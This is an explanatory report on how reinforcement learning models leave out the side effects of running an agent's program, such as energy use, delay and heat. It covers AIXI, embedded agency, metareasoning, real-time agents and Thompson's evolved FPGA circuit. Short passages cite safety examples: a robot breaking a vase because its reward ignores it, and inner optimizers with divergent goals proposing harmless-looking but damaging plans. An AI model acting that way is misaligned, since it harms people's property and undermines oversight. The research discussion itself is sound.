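# Side effects of running an agent's algorithm, and why reinforcement learning leaves them out

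## How reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a program that plays backgammon, a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria, or a robot that picks up empty cans. In each case, a computer runs code that picks an action, and the action changes something in the world. The standard theory describes the effect of the action in detail but leaves out the effects of running the code, which takes time, draws power and warms the machine whichever action it picks.

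A policy maps what the agent has seen and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. A program is a piece of code that computes a policy, and many different programs can compute the same policy. If two programs compute the same policy but affect the world differently because of how they run, that difference is a side effect of execution.

### The loop and its equations

Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, set out the usual model. Agent and environment interact in discrete steps. At step t the agent receives the state of the environment, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. In many problems the agent sees only part of the state, and what it receives is then an observation. The environment's behaviour is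 summed up in a transition function,

P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that the next state is s′ given that the present state is s and the agent takes action a. A similar function gives the expected reward. The process is a Markov decision process if these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. In that case a policy needs only the present state, and π(a | s) denotes the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

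The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards. For tasks without a natural end, later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

To compute the expectation, one lists every course that events might take and weights each by its probability. The probability of the course s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on is a product:

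P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Every factor in the product is either a fact about the environment or a value of the function π, and no symbol stands for the code that computes π. A lookup table that answers at once and a search that runs for an hour therefore get the same J if they compute the same π, and the notation alone is enough to show this.

### Two programs, one policy

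Let J(p) be the expected return that a machine running program p would actually collect. This report introduces a working definition, not standard in the field, under which execution has side effects when two programs p and q compute the same policy but J(p) differs from J(q). This is narrower than the general idea because it covers only differences that affect the reward. For example, two programs could warm a room by different amounts and still earn the same return.

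Suppose a robot starts with 100 units of charge, receives 1 unit of reward at each step, and uses 1 unit of charge on each action. Computing uses another 1 unit per step under program p and 4 under program q. The two programs choose identical actions for as long as they run. Under p, the robot uses 2 units of charge per step, so it lasts 50 steps and receives a total reward of 50. Under q, it uses 5 units per step, so it lasts 20 steps and receives 20. A model that counts only the charge used by actions predicts 100 steps and a reward of 100 for both programs. That prediction is too high by a factor of two for p and five for q, and it ranks the programs as equal even though p receives more reward.

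Sutton and Barto describe a battery-powered robot that collects soda cans in an office. Its charge is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Searching runs the battery down with some probability, and if the battery dies during a search, the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. Waiting leaves the charge unchanged with probability 1, so the robot could wait forever while its computer went on deciding, at every step, to wait. Sutton and Barto offer the robot as a simple illustration, and in a real machine the wheels and arm may well draw far more power than the processor. But to include the energy used by computing, the model would have to let the battery run down during waiting too.

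### Where the boundary runs

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment inside the robot's body, not around it. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so motors, sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton are outside the agent, as is the machinery that computes the reward. By the same rule, the battery and the temperature of the processor are also outside. This leaves the agent as a decision-maker with no physical properties.

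This assumed division is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct things that interact. The agent sends actions across the boundary and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else crosses it.

The theory treats computation as a limit on how well the agent can choose. Sutton and Barto stress that the computing power and memory available at each step are always a critical constraint. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving the equations for its optimal values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) places the agent inside its environment as an automaton, a machine with a finite set of internal states, and shows that the size of that set bounds the agent's capacity and hence the behaviours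 it can produce. In both treatments, too little computation means a worse policy. Programs p and q each compute their policy without error, but their computations affect the battery differently.

### Why the theory leaves execution out

This omission is useful because it lets researchers compare policies without considering what they run on. A result about a policy holds on a laptop and in a data centre, and it still holds after a programmer rewrites the code to run twice as fast. The omission also separates the problem of what to compute from the problem of how to compute it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues for this separation by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Perfect chess then becomes trivial, but driving a car does not, because nobody has yet defined the driving problem well enough for a computer to solve it. Researchers who started with hardware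 might never get as far as the difficulty of defining the problem.

A further reason is that the theory's central concepts are defined for functions. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy from every state. Such a policy is called optimal, and regret is the reward an agent loses compared with it. Both concepts require a policy to have a single value, which it no longer has once J depends on the program. If the robot above instead ran a cruder policy that earned only 0.8 a step and took no measurable charge to compute, it would last 100 steps and earn 80, more than it earns by running the supposedly optimal policy with either p or q.

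Optimality can also be defined for programs instead of policies. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguished an agent's program from its behaviour and looked for the best program on a given machine. They called this property bounded optimality and argued that artificial intelligence could usefully be characterized as the study of it. They also introduced a weaker, asymptotic version that they thought might prove more robust and tractable. Optimality for policies does not need to be weakened in this way, at least in theory, which helps to explain why it became the standard definition.

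Simulated benchmarks also typically separate the agent from its environment by running the environment as its own piece of software. The agent's code sends it an action, and it returns a new state and a reward, then does nothing until the next action arrives. The speed of the agent's program therefore doesn't affect the task. The formalism permits this because its time steps need not correspond to fixed intervals of real time. The model is correct for such a benchmark because the simulated world contains no battery that the agent's processor could drain, and the score doesn't include the real electricity bill.

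Habit may also help explain the omission. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists as one of its dogmas the "environment spotlight", the field's tendency to model environments rather than agents. Researchers who write a lot about P and little about whatever computes π will not often notice that computing π can disturb P.

### AIXI, the purest case

The assumption appears in its purest form in AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts well in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one it is in. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation it requires.

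Hutter models agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes and take turns. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other, which the agent then reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations. Hutter specifies that the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment cannot read the tape on which the agent does all its thinking. Any battery in this world would be part of the environment, and the agent's thinking could not drain it.

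The value of an agent depends only on its exchange with the environment. If the environment is deterministic, agent p and environment q together determine one sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and the value of p is the sum of those rewards. Hutter uses p for both the machine and the function it computes, which is harmless in this setting because two machines that compute the same function always have the same value. If several agents tie for the highest value, he suggests picking the first in lexicographic order to make the choice definite. For the battery robot, lexicographic order would then determine whether the return is 50 or 20.

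AIXI does not know q, so it considers every possible program q for the environment and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Short programs, which describe simple worlds, get more weight. For any sequence of actions a₁…aₘ, let

w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

be the total weight of the programs that would answer those actions with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. In cycle k the agent chooses

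aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where each "max" runs over the action in one cycle, from k up to the final cycle m, and each sum runs over the observations and rewards that might follow it. The agent looks ahead through every possible future, assumes that it will choose well at each later turn, and takes the action with the highest weighted reward. The expression contains actions, observations, rewards and candidate programs for the environment. The enormous labour of evaluating it appears nowhere, and no hypothesis under consideration has the environment respond to that labour directly.

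Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which outperforms every agent limited to time t and program length l. Its computation time is of the order t · 2^l, and for programs of 100 bits the factor 2^l is about 10³⁰. In the model, the environment does not change during this computation.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and observe that a real general intelligence would need to be aware that its computations obey the laws of physics. The failing they emphasize is that AIXI takes its policy to be fixed, so that nothing in the world can overwrite it. Side effects of execution go in the other direction, from the computation to the world, and the same separation between agent and environment rules them out too.

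Wyeth and Hutter examine a repair they call joint AIXI, which predicts the agent's actions and percepts together, as a single sequence produced by a single set of rules. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that only returns its last action. They leave open whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. Even if they would not, the repair only partly addresses side effects of computing, because the history still consists of actions and percepts, and such an effect can enter it only through what the agent perceives afterwards.

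The boundary between agent and environment also causes problems when the environment contains other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation with well-defined channels, and points out that a world containing a second AIXI is outside the class of environments the first AIXI can consider. The guarantees proved for AIXI then no longer apply.

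### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-known version of this contrast, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, without worrying about how he might change or what subroutines he might have to run. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her thinking is one of the processes in that world.

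Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy embedded. In their account, embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. The first and last of these properties are the ones that matter for execution. If no fixed list defines how the agent can affect the world, the current drawn by a processor counts as an influence just as the current sent to a motor does.

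Demski and Garrabrant's survey divides the subject into decision theory, world-models small enough to fit inside the agent, building trustworthy successors, and keeping an agent's own subsystems in line. It does not discuss heat or power. The last topic is the closest to a side effect of running the algorithm. An agent that searches through a rich enough space of possibilities may accidentally start other optimizers inside its own computation, with goals that differ from its own. In the example they give, though, the harm still comes through the agent's actions. A sub-agent devoted to making money proposes plans that look harmless but cause damage when they are carried out.

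The same survey contains what may be the best argument for keeping the boundary. In a Markov decision process, P(s′ | s, a) has an entry for every available action, even those the agent never takes, so the process always defines what would happen if the agent acted differently. This is harder to define for Emmy. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the five. Her probability of taking the ten is then zero, so the usual formula for the expected result of taking it divides zero by zero.

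In a stranger version, the agent searches for proofs about what its choices would bring. If it proves that the five leads to more money than the ten, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. It receives whichever bill it picks. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that it will find a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent acts on the proof, and the second half of the statement is then true only because the agent never takes the ten. This cannot happen in a Cartesian model, but anyone who wants to put the program back into the world has to find another way to prevent it.

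### Side effects of actions

In the AI safety literature, "side effect" usually refers to what an agent's actions do to the world, not to the effects of running its algorithm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023) defines negative side effects as undesirable changes to the world that the explicit objective allows.

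The standard model can represent all of this. "Vase standing" and "vase broken" are different states, and P gives the probability of passing from one to the other when the robot drives straight ahead. The mistake is in the reward, and the remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss mainly change the objective. One remedy is a penalty for change. The simplest version penalizes the agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one, but they reject it because the agent would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as one in which the robot moves none of its motors.

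This comparison would not detect a side effect of execution, because the baseline is a policy, and a policy does not specify which program computes it. A robot that stands still while running q loses 4 units of charge per step to computing. If q also runs in the baseline, the loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The broken vase, by contrast, is a consequence of the action, because it breaks whether p or q chose the route.

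### Adding the effect to the state

A defender of the standard model could reply that the state can include any known effect. If heat matters, for example, the state can include temperature. Sutton and Barto even require this, saying that a Markov state must include every aspect of the past interaction that makes a difference to the future. Current practice also defines the state broadly. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, notes that many modern environments with language, memory or tool use violate the Markov assumption, and it allows the state to correspond to historical context or to representations inside the agent.

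The reply is right as far as it goes, but the battery example shows that a longer list of state variables is not enough. The robot's charge can be in the state from the start. What the model gets wrong is the rule by which the charge changes. From a charge of 100, after the same action, the next charge is 98 under p and 95 under q, and a function of s and a alone cannot return both. The transition has to depend on the program as well:

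P(s′ | s, a, p)

Dependence on the policy as a whole would not help, since p and q share one.

The defender can assume that the program never changes. A robot that learned its transition function from experience while running p would record a drain of 2 units per action and correctly predict a return of 50. That is probably all an engineer needs for a controller whose code stays the same. But the same transition function also predicts 50 for q, which earns 20, so it fails once someone updates the software from p to q. It also fails for an agent that thinks longer in some situations than in others, unless the state records whatever determines how long it thinks.

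The defender can also include the program's identity in the state. This is mathematically legitimate and restores the form P(s′ | s, a). But a policy's value then depends on the program and machine that run it, so the comparisons and regret bounds that made the abstraction attractive must also be stated relative to a program and machine. Sutton and Barto suggest another option by allowing some actions to be "totally mental or computational", so that the agent could choose its computations as it chooses its movements.

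All of these repairs assume that somebody knows what each program does when it runs. A short trial can reveal a drain of 4 units a step. But if a program ruins the machine on its first run, the trial itself does the damage. Cases like this make such effects hard for a theory of learning to handle.

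## Time that passes while the agent computes

Every program takes time to run, so delay is probably the most common way computing affects an agent's return. The standard model leaves delay out because its environment stays the same until the agent acts. The agent can spend a microsecond or a week choosing an action and still act on the state it reasoned about, whereas a real environment keeps changing while the agent computes.

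*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the synchronous and real-time cases as two short loops. In the synchronous loop, the state updates only after the agent has returned an action. The real-time loop adds an update interval. At the end of each interval, the environment applies the agent's action if one is ready and a null action if not, and the state changes in either case. If the interval is long enough that an action is always ready, the real-time loop behaves like the synchronous one.

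Delay can change the return, as in the example of an automatic mail sorter from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. The machine scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin, but it jams if the next letter arrives before it finishes. Suppose letters arrive once a second. Program p reads an address in half a second and program q takes two seconds, but both choose the same bin for every address. The machine sorts all the mail when it runs p but jams on the first letter when it runs q. The two programs compute the same policy but earn different returns, so delay meets the working definition of a side effect of execution.

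### Whether delay belongs to the policy

The formal definitions in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* lead to the opposite conclusion. Russell and Subramanian's agent function gives an output at every clock tick, which may be a null action if the program is still working. One second after the first letter enters the machine, p has already named a bin and q has output only null actions, so the two programs implement different functions. A program's value is defined as the value of the function it implements on its machine. On this account, the jam results from q's outputs at each tick, and the standard model can represent it.

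The disagreement is about what a policy takes as input. In the usual model, a history has one entry per decision, however long the decision took, and p and q have the same policy. If a history has one entry per tick instead, their policies differ, but a program's policy then depends on the hardware. On a processor four times as fast, q would read an address in half a second and have the same policy as p. A given machine may also be unable to implement the best policy. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the best move only after its clock had run out, and Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer could play perfect chess under tournament rules.

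Both definitions are coherent. The first keeps a policy independent of the machine that runs it, so delay has to count as a side effect. The second includes delay in the policy, which then depends on the machine. Delay is the only side effect that the second definition includes. For example, two mail sorters that name the same bin at the same tick can still draw different amounts of power, and a function from percepts to actions doesn't represent that difference.

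### One step in which to choose

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a version of the standard model in which the agent has exactly one time step to select an action. While the environment moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ under the action aₜ, which the agent chose earlier, the agent computes aₜ₊₁. The probability of the next state and action together is

κ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

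The first factor describes the environment changing under the old action, and the second describes the agent choosing the new one. The new action cannot depend on sₜ₊₁, because the agent has not seen that state yet. The policy also needs the previous action as an input. For example, while a car's controller is choosing the next command, the car keeps turning at the last angle it received, so its position and speed alone do not determine where it will be when the next command takes effect.

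The extended state lets us translate between the two models. For any environment E, Ramstedt and Pal construct an ordinary decision process whose states are pairs (s, a). An action chosen in this process becomes part of the next state and affects the original environment one step later. They prove that a policy produces the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, whether it acts turn by turn in the new process or in real time in E. The new process copies the chosen action into the next state with probability 1, so summing over the possible choices leaves the product above.

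A second theorem shows that the real-time model can also express turn-based games such as chess. Ramstedt and Pal add a variable that records whether the agent or the environment is to move, and the environment changes only on every other step. Algorithms designed for either model can therefore run in the other. Ramstedt and Pal also note that their process is equivalent to one that researchers already used for constant one-step delays, though those researchers assumed the delays came from outside the agent.

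Although the real-time model is equivalent to the usual one in theory, a leading algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic did worse on simulated robots when it had to act in real time. Ramstedt and Pal had predicted this because an action affects the reward one step later than usual, so the algorithm needs two updates to learn an effect it would otherwise learn in one. Their own algorithm, which has the one-step delay built in, learned faster and received more reward under the real-time constraint. In four of six environments it even beat Soft Actor-Critic without the constraint, but they attribute that to a change in the neural network that the real-time model permits, so the result does not suggest that delay is harmless.

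These theorems support the defender of the standard model, who can account for a known delay by adding it to the environment. *TriFinger* (2020), which describes an open-source robot for dexterity research, similarly closes the gap between real-time control and the usual decision process so that standard software can drive the robot. But Ramstedt and Pal's translation works because every program gets the same delay, and it leaves out how delays vary between programs. A program that needs half a step has to wait for the next observation, and one that needs three steps has to run in stages. If each step of the mail sorter lasts one second, the model describes p correctly but does not fit q.

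### How regret depends on computing time

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, let the delay vary and asked how much reward it costs. In their model, the environment follows a default behaviour whenever the agent has no action ready, such as standing still. Let m be the average length of an environment step, c the average time the agent takes to compute an action, and i the average interval between its actions. Over T seconds, regret splits into three parts:

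regret(T) = learning + inaction + delay.

In the worst case, up to constant factors, the parts grow as follows:

- learning: at least √(T/i)
- inaction: (T/i) · (i − m)/m
- delay: at least (T/i) · E[1 − p*^(c/m)], with c/m rounded up to a whole number of steps

The learning term is the loss from exploring, which every agent incurs. The inaction term counts the steps on which the default behaviour ran because no action was ready. The delay term accounts for actions chosen for a state that has since changed. The quantity p* measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the most likely next state, minimised over all states and actions.

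If a game runs at 60 steps a second and an agent needs a tenth of a second to compute each action, one at a time, then i equals c and the inaction term is 50 steps a second without a chosen action. Learning regret per second shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, but the 50 lost steps remain because experience doesn't make the program faster. If the agent also stops for 0.2 seconds to learn after each action, the interval grows to about 0.3 seconds and the default behaviour controls about 57 of every 60 steps.

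Riemer and colleagues propose running several copies of the policy at once, with staggered starts, and prove that with enough copies the inaction regret per second goes to zero, however long each action takes to compute. Six copies, each starting a sixtieth of a second after the one before, supply an action at every step. The delay remains, since each action still responds to a state six steps old. In a deterministic environment, p* is 1 and the delay term is zero. If p* is 0.99, the bracket in the delay term is about 0.06, and if p* is 0.9, it is about 0.47.

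Their experiments support this analysis. They ran Game Boy and Atari games at the speed of the original consoles, with networks of up to a billion parameters. In Tetris, agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play once their networks reached a million parameters, while staggered agents kept earning much higher rewards as the networks grew. In the Atari game Krull, which is predictable, large staggered agents surpassed human scores despite the delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, the delay made it very hard for agents to keep up with human players.

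Staggering recovers lost time by using more hardware. The number of copies needed grew roughly in proportion to the computing time, and each copy ran on its own processor core, so networks that needed more than 40 copies had to run on several machines. Riemer and colleagues assume ideal hardware and leave the trade-offs to later work. Running 40 copies of a policy presumably draws far more power than running one, and their measure of regret does not include power. On a battery-powered robot, staggering could therefore save time but drain the battery faster.

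### Language models against a clock

Delay matters more for agents built on large language models, which often write thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning before they act. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on three games, each scored from 0 to 1: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. The game advanced one step each time the agent had produced a set number of tokens, and used a default move if the agent had not answered by then.

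One agent planned without a time limit and then carried out several moves. As the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In one game of Snake, it hit a wall because it followed a sound plan for a position the snake had already left. Another agent had to answer within every step. Time pressure hardly affected it, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. A combined system ran both kinds of reasoning in parallel and let the fast part read the slow part's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 on the hardest games. Like staggering, the combined system uses more computation to reduce the harm done by slow computation.

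Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model on Frogger and Snake to test whether an agent could learn to manage its own delay. A model trained in games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward when the update interval shrank to 50 tokens. On familiar Snake tasks at that speed, it scored 0.02. Training the same model in games that did not pause raised the score to 0.55. Showing it new states while it reasoned brought the score to 0.60, and starting training at a slow speed and gradually raising it brought the score to 0.85. On an unfamiliar Snake task, the final score was only 0.60. The experiment covers two simple games and one small model, but it shows that an agent can learn to manage the delay caused by its own thinking if that delay has consequences in its training environment.

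Both of these tests measure time in tokens, which makes them repeatable on any hardware. But they leave out hardware speed, which matters for side effects of execution, because a fast machine and a slow one that write the same tokens get the same score. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used a real clock instead. It introduced 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, and ran each one live, slowed down, or paused between the agent's observation and its action.

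OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% when they ran 16 times slower, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused while it computed. Slowing a game by a factor of 64 is roughly equivalent to running the model on a machine 64 times faster. The model and its settings did not change between runs, so the experiment comes close to measuring a side effect of execution directly, and the effect is large. The games are hard for people too, though less so. One author solved 9 of the 20 games he or she played for the first time.

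The same experiment shows why a better policy may not earn more reward. Astra solved 75% of the games at its highest reasoning setting and 58% at its lowest when the games were paused while it reasoned, but only 9% and 8% when they ran live. The extra reasoning improved its decisions, but the time it took cancelled almost all of the gain. Aggarwal and Welleck also let the model write code during the games. Astra wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its live score rose to 31%.

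### Putting a price on computation

An agent that faces a clock has to decide when further thinking is worth the time. Researchers call reasoning about this decision metareasoning. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, I. J. Good described the aim in 1971 as maximizing expected utility while taking the costs of deliberation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the theoretical foundations in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action inside the agent, with a value that the agent can compare with the value of acting at once:

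value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing.

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two routes. Route A is worth 5. Route B is worth 8 if a bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely, so B is worth 4 on average. Without further computation, the robot takes A and gets 5. It could first run a simulation that would tell it whether the bridge is open. Half the time it would then take B and get 8, and half the time it would take A and get 5, for an average of 6.5, which is 1.5 better than taking A without simulating. If each second of delay reduces the payoff by 0.3 and the simulation takes 2 seconds, the delay takes away 0.6 and the value of the computation is 0.9, so the robot should run it. On a slower machine that needs 6 seconds, the delay takes away 1.8 and the value is −0.3, so the robot should take A immediately.

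A computation can improve the decision only if its result might change what the agent does. If route A were worth 9, no simulation result for B would change the agent's choice, and running the simulation would only lose the agent 0.6.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, extended this idea to sequences of computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the resulting model as a separate Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the transition function describes how each computation changes the beliefs. Each computation earns a negative reward. When no further computation has positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best. This model solves the problem of two programs with one policy, because a program that thinks longer takes more actions and receives more negative reward.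 Vanessa Kosoy's metacognitive agents can similarly choose which programs to run and learn from the outputs.

However, a fixed penalty per second is often a poor description of time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives an example in which one decision rule has quality 0.5 after 5 seconds of computing and another has quality 0.7 after 7 seconds. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, their values are 0.25 and 0.35, so the slower rule is better. If the penalty is replaced by a deadline that falls at random within the first 10 seconds, the ranking reverses. The slower rule meets the deadline 30% of the time, which gives it a value of 0.21, while the faster rule meets it half the time and still has a value of 0.25.

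Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, offer a more general treatment, in which thinking has consequences in the world. Their examples are a drone that gravity pulls down while it plans and a Mars rover that plans while a sandstorm approaches. An agent thinks by choosing a special action called NOP, for "no operation", and the environment then changes in whatever way it does when the agent is idle. The state consists of the world's state s and the planner's internal configuration χ, and when the agent thinks, the probability of the next state is

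T(s, NOP, s′) · T_B(χ, χ′),

where T_B describes the planner's next step. The drone's fall is thus a predictable result of deciding to think.

The product cannot represent some other side effects, because its first factor does not contain χ. The world therefore changes in the same way whichever instruction the planner is executing. In this model, two computations of equal length must have the same effect on the drone, even if one makes the processor work much harder and drains the battery faster. To represent that difference, the first factor would also have to depend on χ, and someone would have to know what that dependence is.

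### The cost of deciding what to compute

Metareasoning is itself a computation. In the route example, the robot had to calculate that the simulation was worth 0.9 before running it. If that calculation took 4 seconds, the delay subtracted 1.2 and wiped out the gain. The robot could first work out whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would take time too.

Lin and colleagues formalize this regress. They prove that optimal metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. However, their construction runs the planner to the end to find out what each step of thinking would achieve, so the agent solves the problem before deciding whether to think about it. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. If it does not, it faces a second learning problem. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is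 impractical.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that Russell and Wefald had called optimal metareasoning intractable, and that later work mostly uses a short-sighted approximation. The agent evaluates each further computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. This can go wrong when two computations are useful only together, since neither looks worthwhile alone. Even so, Hay and colleagues found that their approximate rules beat a popular family of rules for choosing simulations, in single decisions and in Go. Metareasoning still takes time with such an approximation, but that time can be small and roughly constant, so a designer can accept it without having the agent calculate whether it is worthwhile on each occasion.

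Training is another way to limit the regress. The agents in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* never calculate the value of a computation. During training, they received less reward when they reasoned too long or too little, and their networks adjusted, so most of the work of deciding how much to think happened before the game began.

None of these methods accounts for a cost that the model omits. *Learning to select computations* states the assumption that computations "have no external effects" and incur only the cost that the reward function assigns to them. Suppose the robot's simulation also uses battery charge that would have earned 1 unit of reward later, and the designer included only the cost of time in the reward function. The robot calculates that the simulation is worth 0.9 and runs it, but the true gain is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The robot will repeat this mistake whenever the same choice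 comes up, even if it calculates the listed costs more accurately.

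## Evolved circuits that relied on effects outside the design

An agent that penalizes its own computations counts only the drawbacks its designer has listed. Some learning methods need no list, because they test candidates on physical hardware and keep the ones that perform best. From the mid-1990s, a few researchers used such methods to design electronic circuits, some of which worked only because of physical effects that nobody had designed into them.

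### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the best-known of these experiments at a conference in 1996. His paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), describes work on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can change by writing new settings to its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell computed a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours. The circuit's program was a string of 1,800 bits that determined all the functions and connections in the corner.

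The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than the delays in its parts, and many people told Thompson this was impossible.

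He used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer bred the other 49 from pairs of parents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and flipped two or three bits in each.

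None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and by generation 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find "utterly absurd". The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the algorithm to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks in all because each test lasted five seconds.

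The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not behaving as logic gates. A gate is a small group of transistors with high amplification, and it produces clean zeros and ones only if the designer follows rules such as letting each output settle before anything else reads it. Thompson imposed none of these rules, so any voltage or delay the transistors produced could contribute to a circuit's score.

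### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He traced every path that led to the output and discarded the cells and wires that weren't on any of them, which left about half. Separately, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if the score did not fall. By the end, the circuit needed only 32 cells.

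Some of the cells that Thompson could not fix without harming performance had no connected path to the output. Most of these had small effects. For example, fixing one of those in the top-left corner added stray pulses or a slight delay. But fixing another cell degraded the circuit severely, even though no neighbour used the result of its function. That cell was not isolated from the circuit, because two active connections passed through it. Thompson concluded that such cells must influence their neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring, and suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

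According to the chip's wiring diagram, holding a cell constant when it has no path to the output should not change the circuit's function, but on the real chip it lowered the score. The circuits before and after this change therefore resemble two programs that compute the same policy but earn different returns. However, their measured outputs also differ, so, as with delay, they count as two policies if the definition of a policy includes the machine.

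### Other regions, chips and temperatures

A circuit that relies on unplanned physical effects may fail when those effects change. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm recovered perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also scored lower, but another member worked perfectly.

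During the experiment the chip stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. Thompson was not surprised, because the circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

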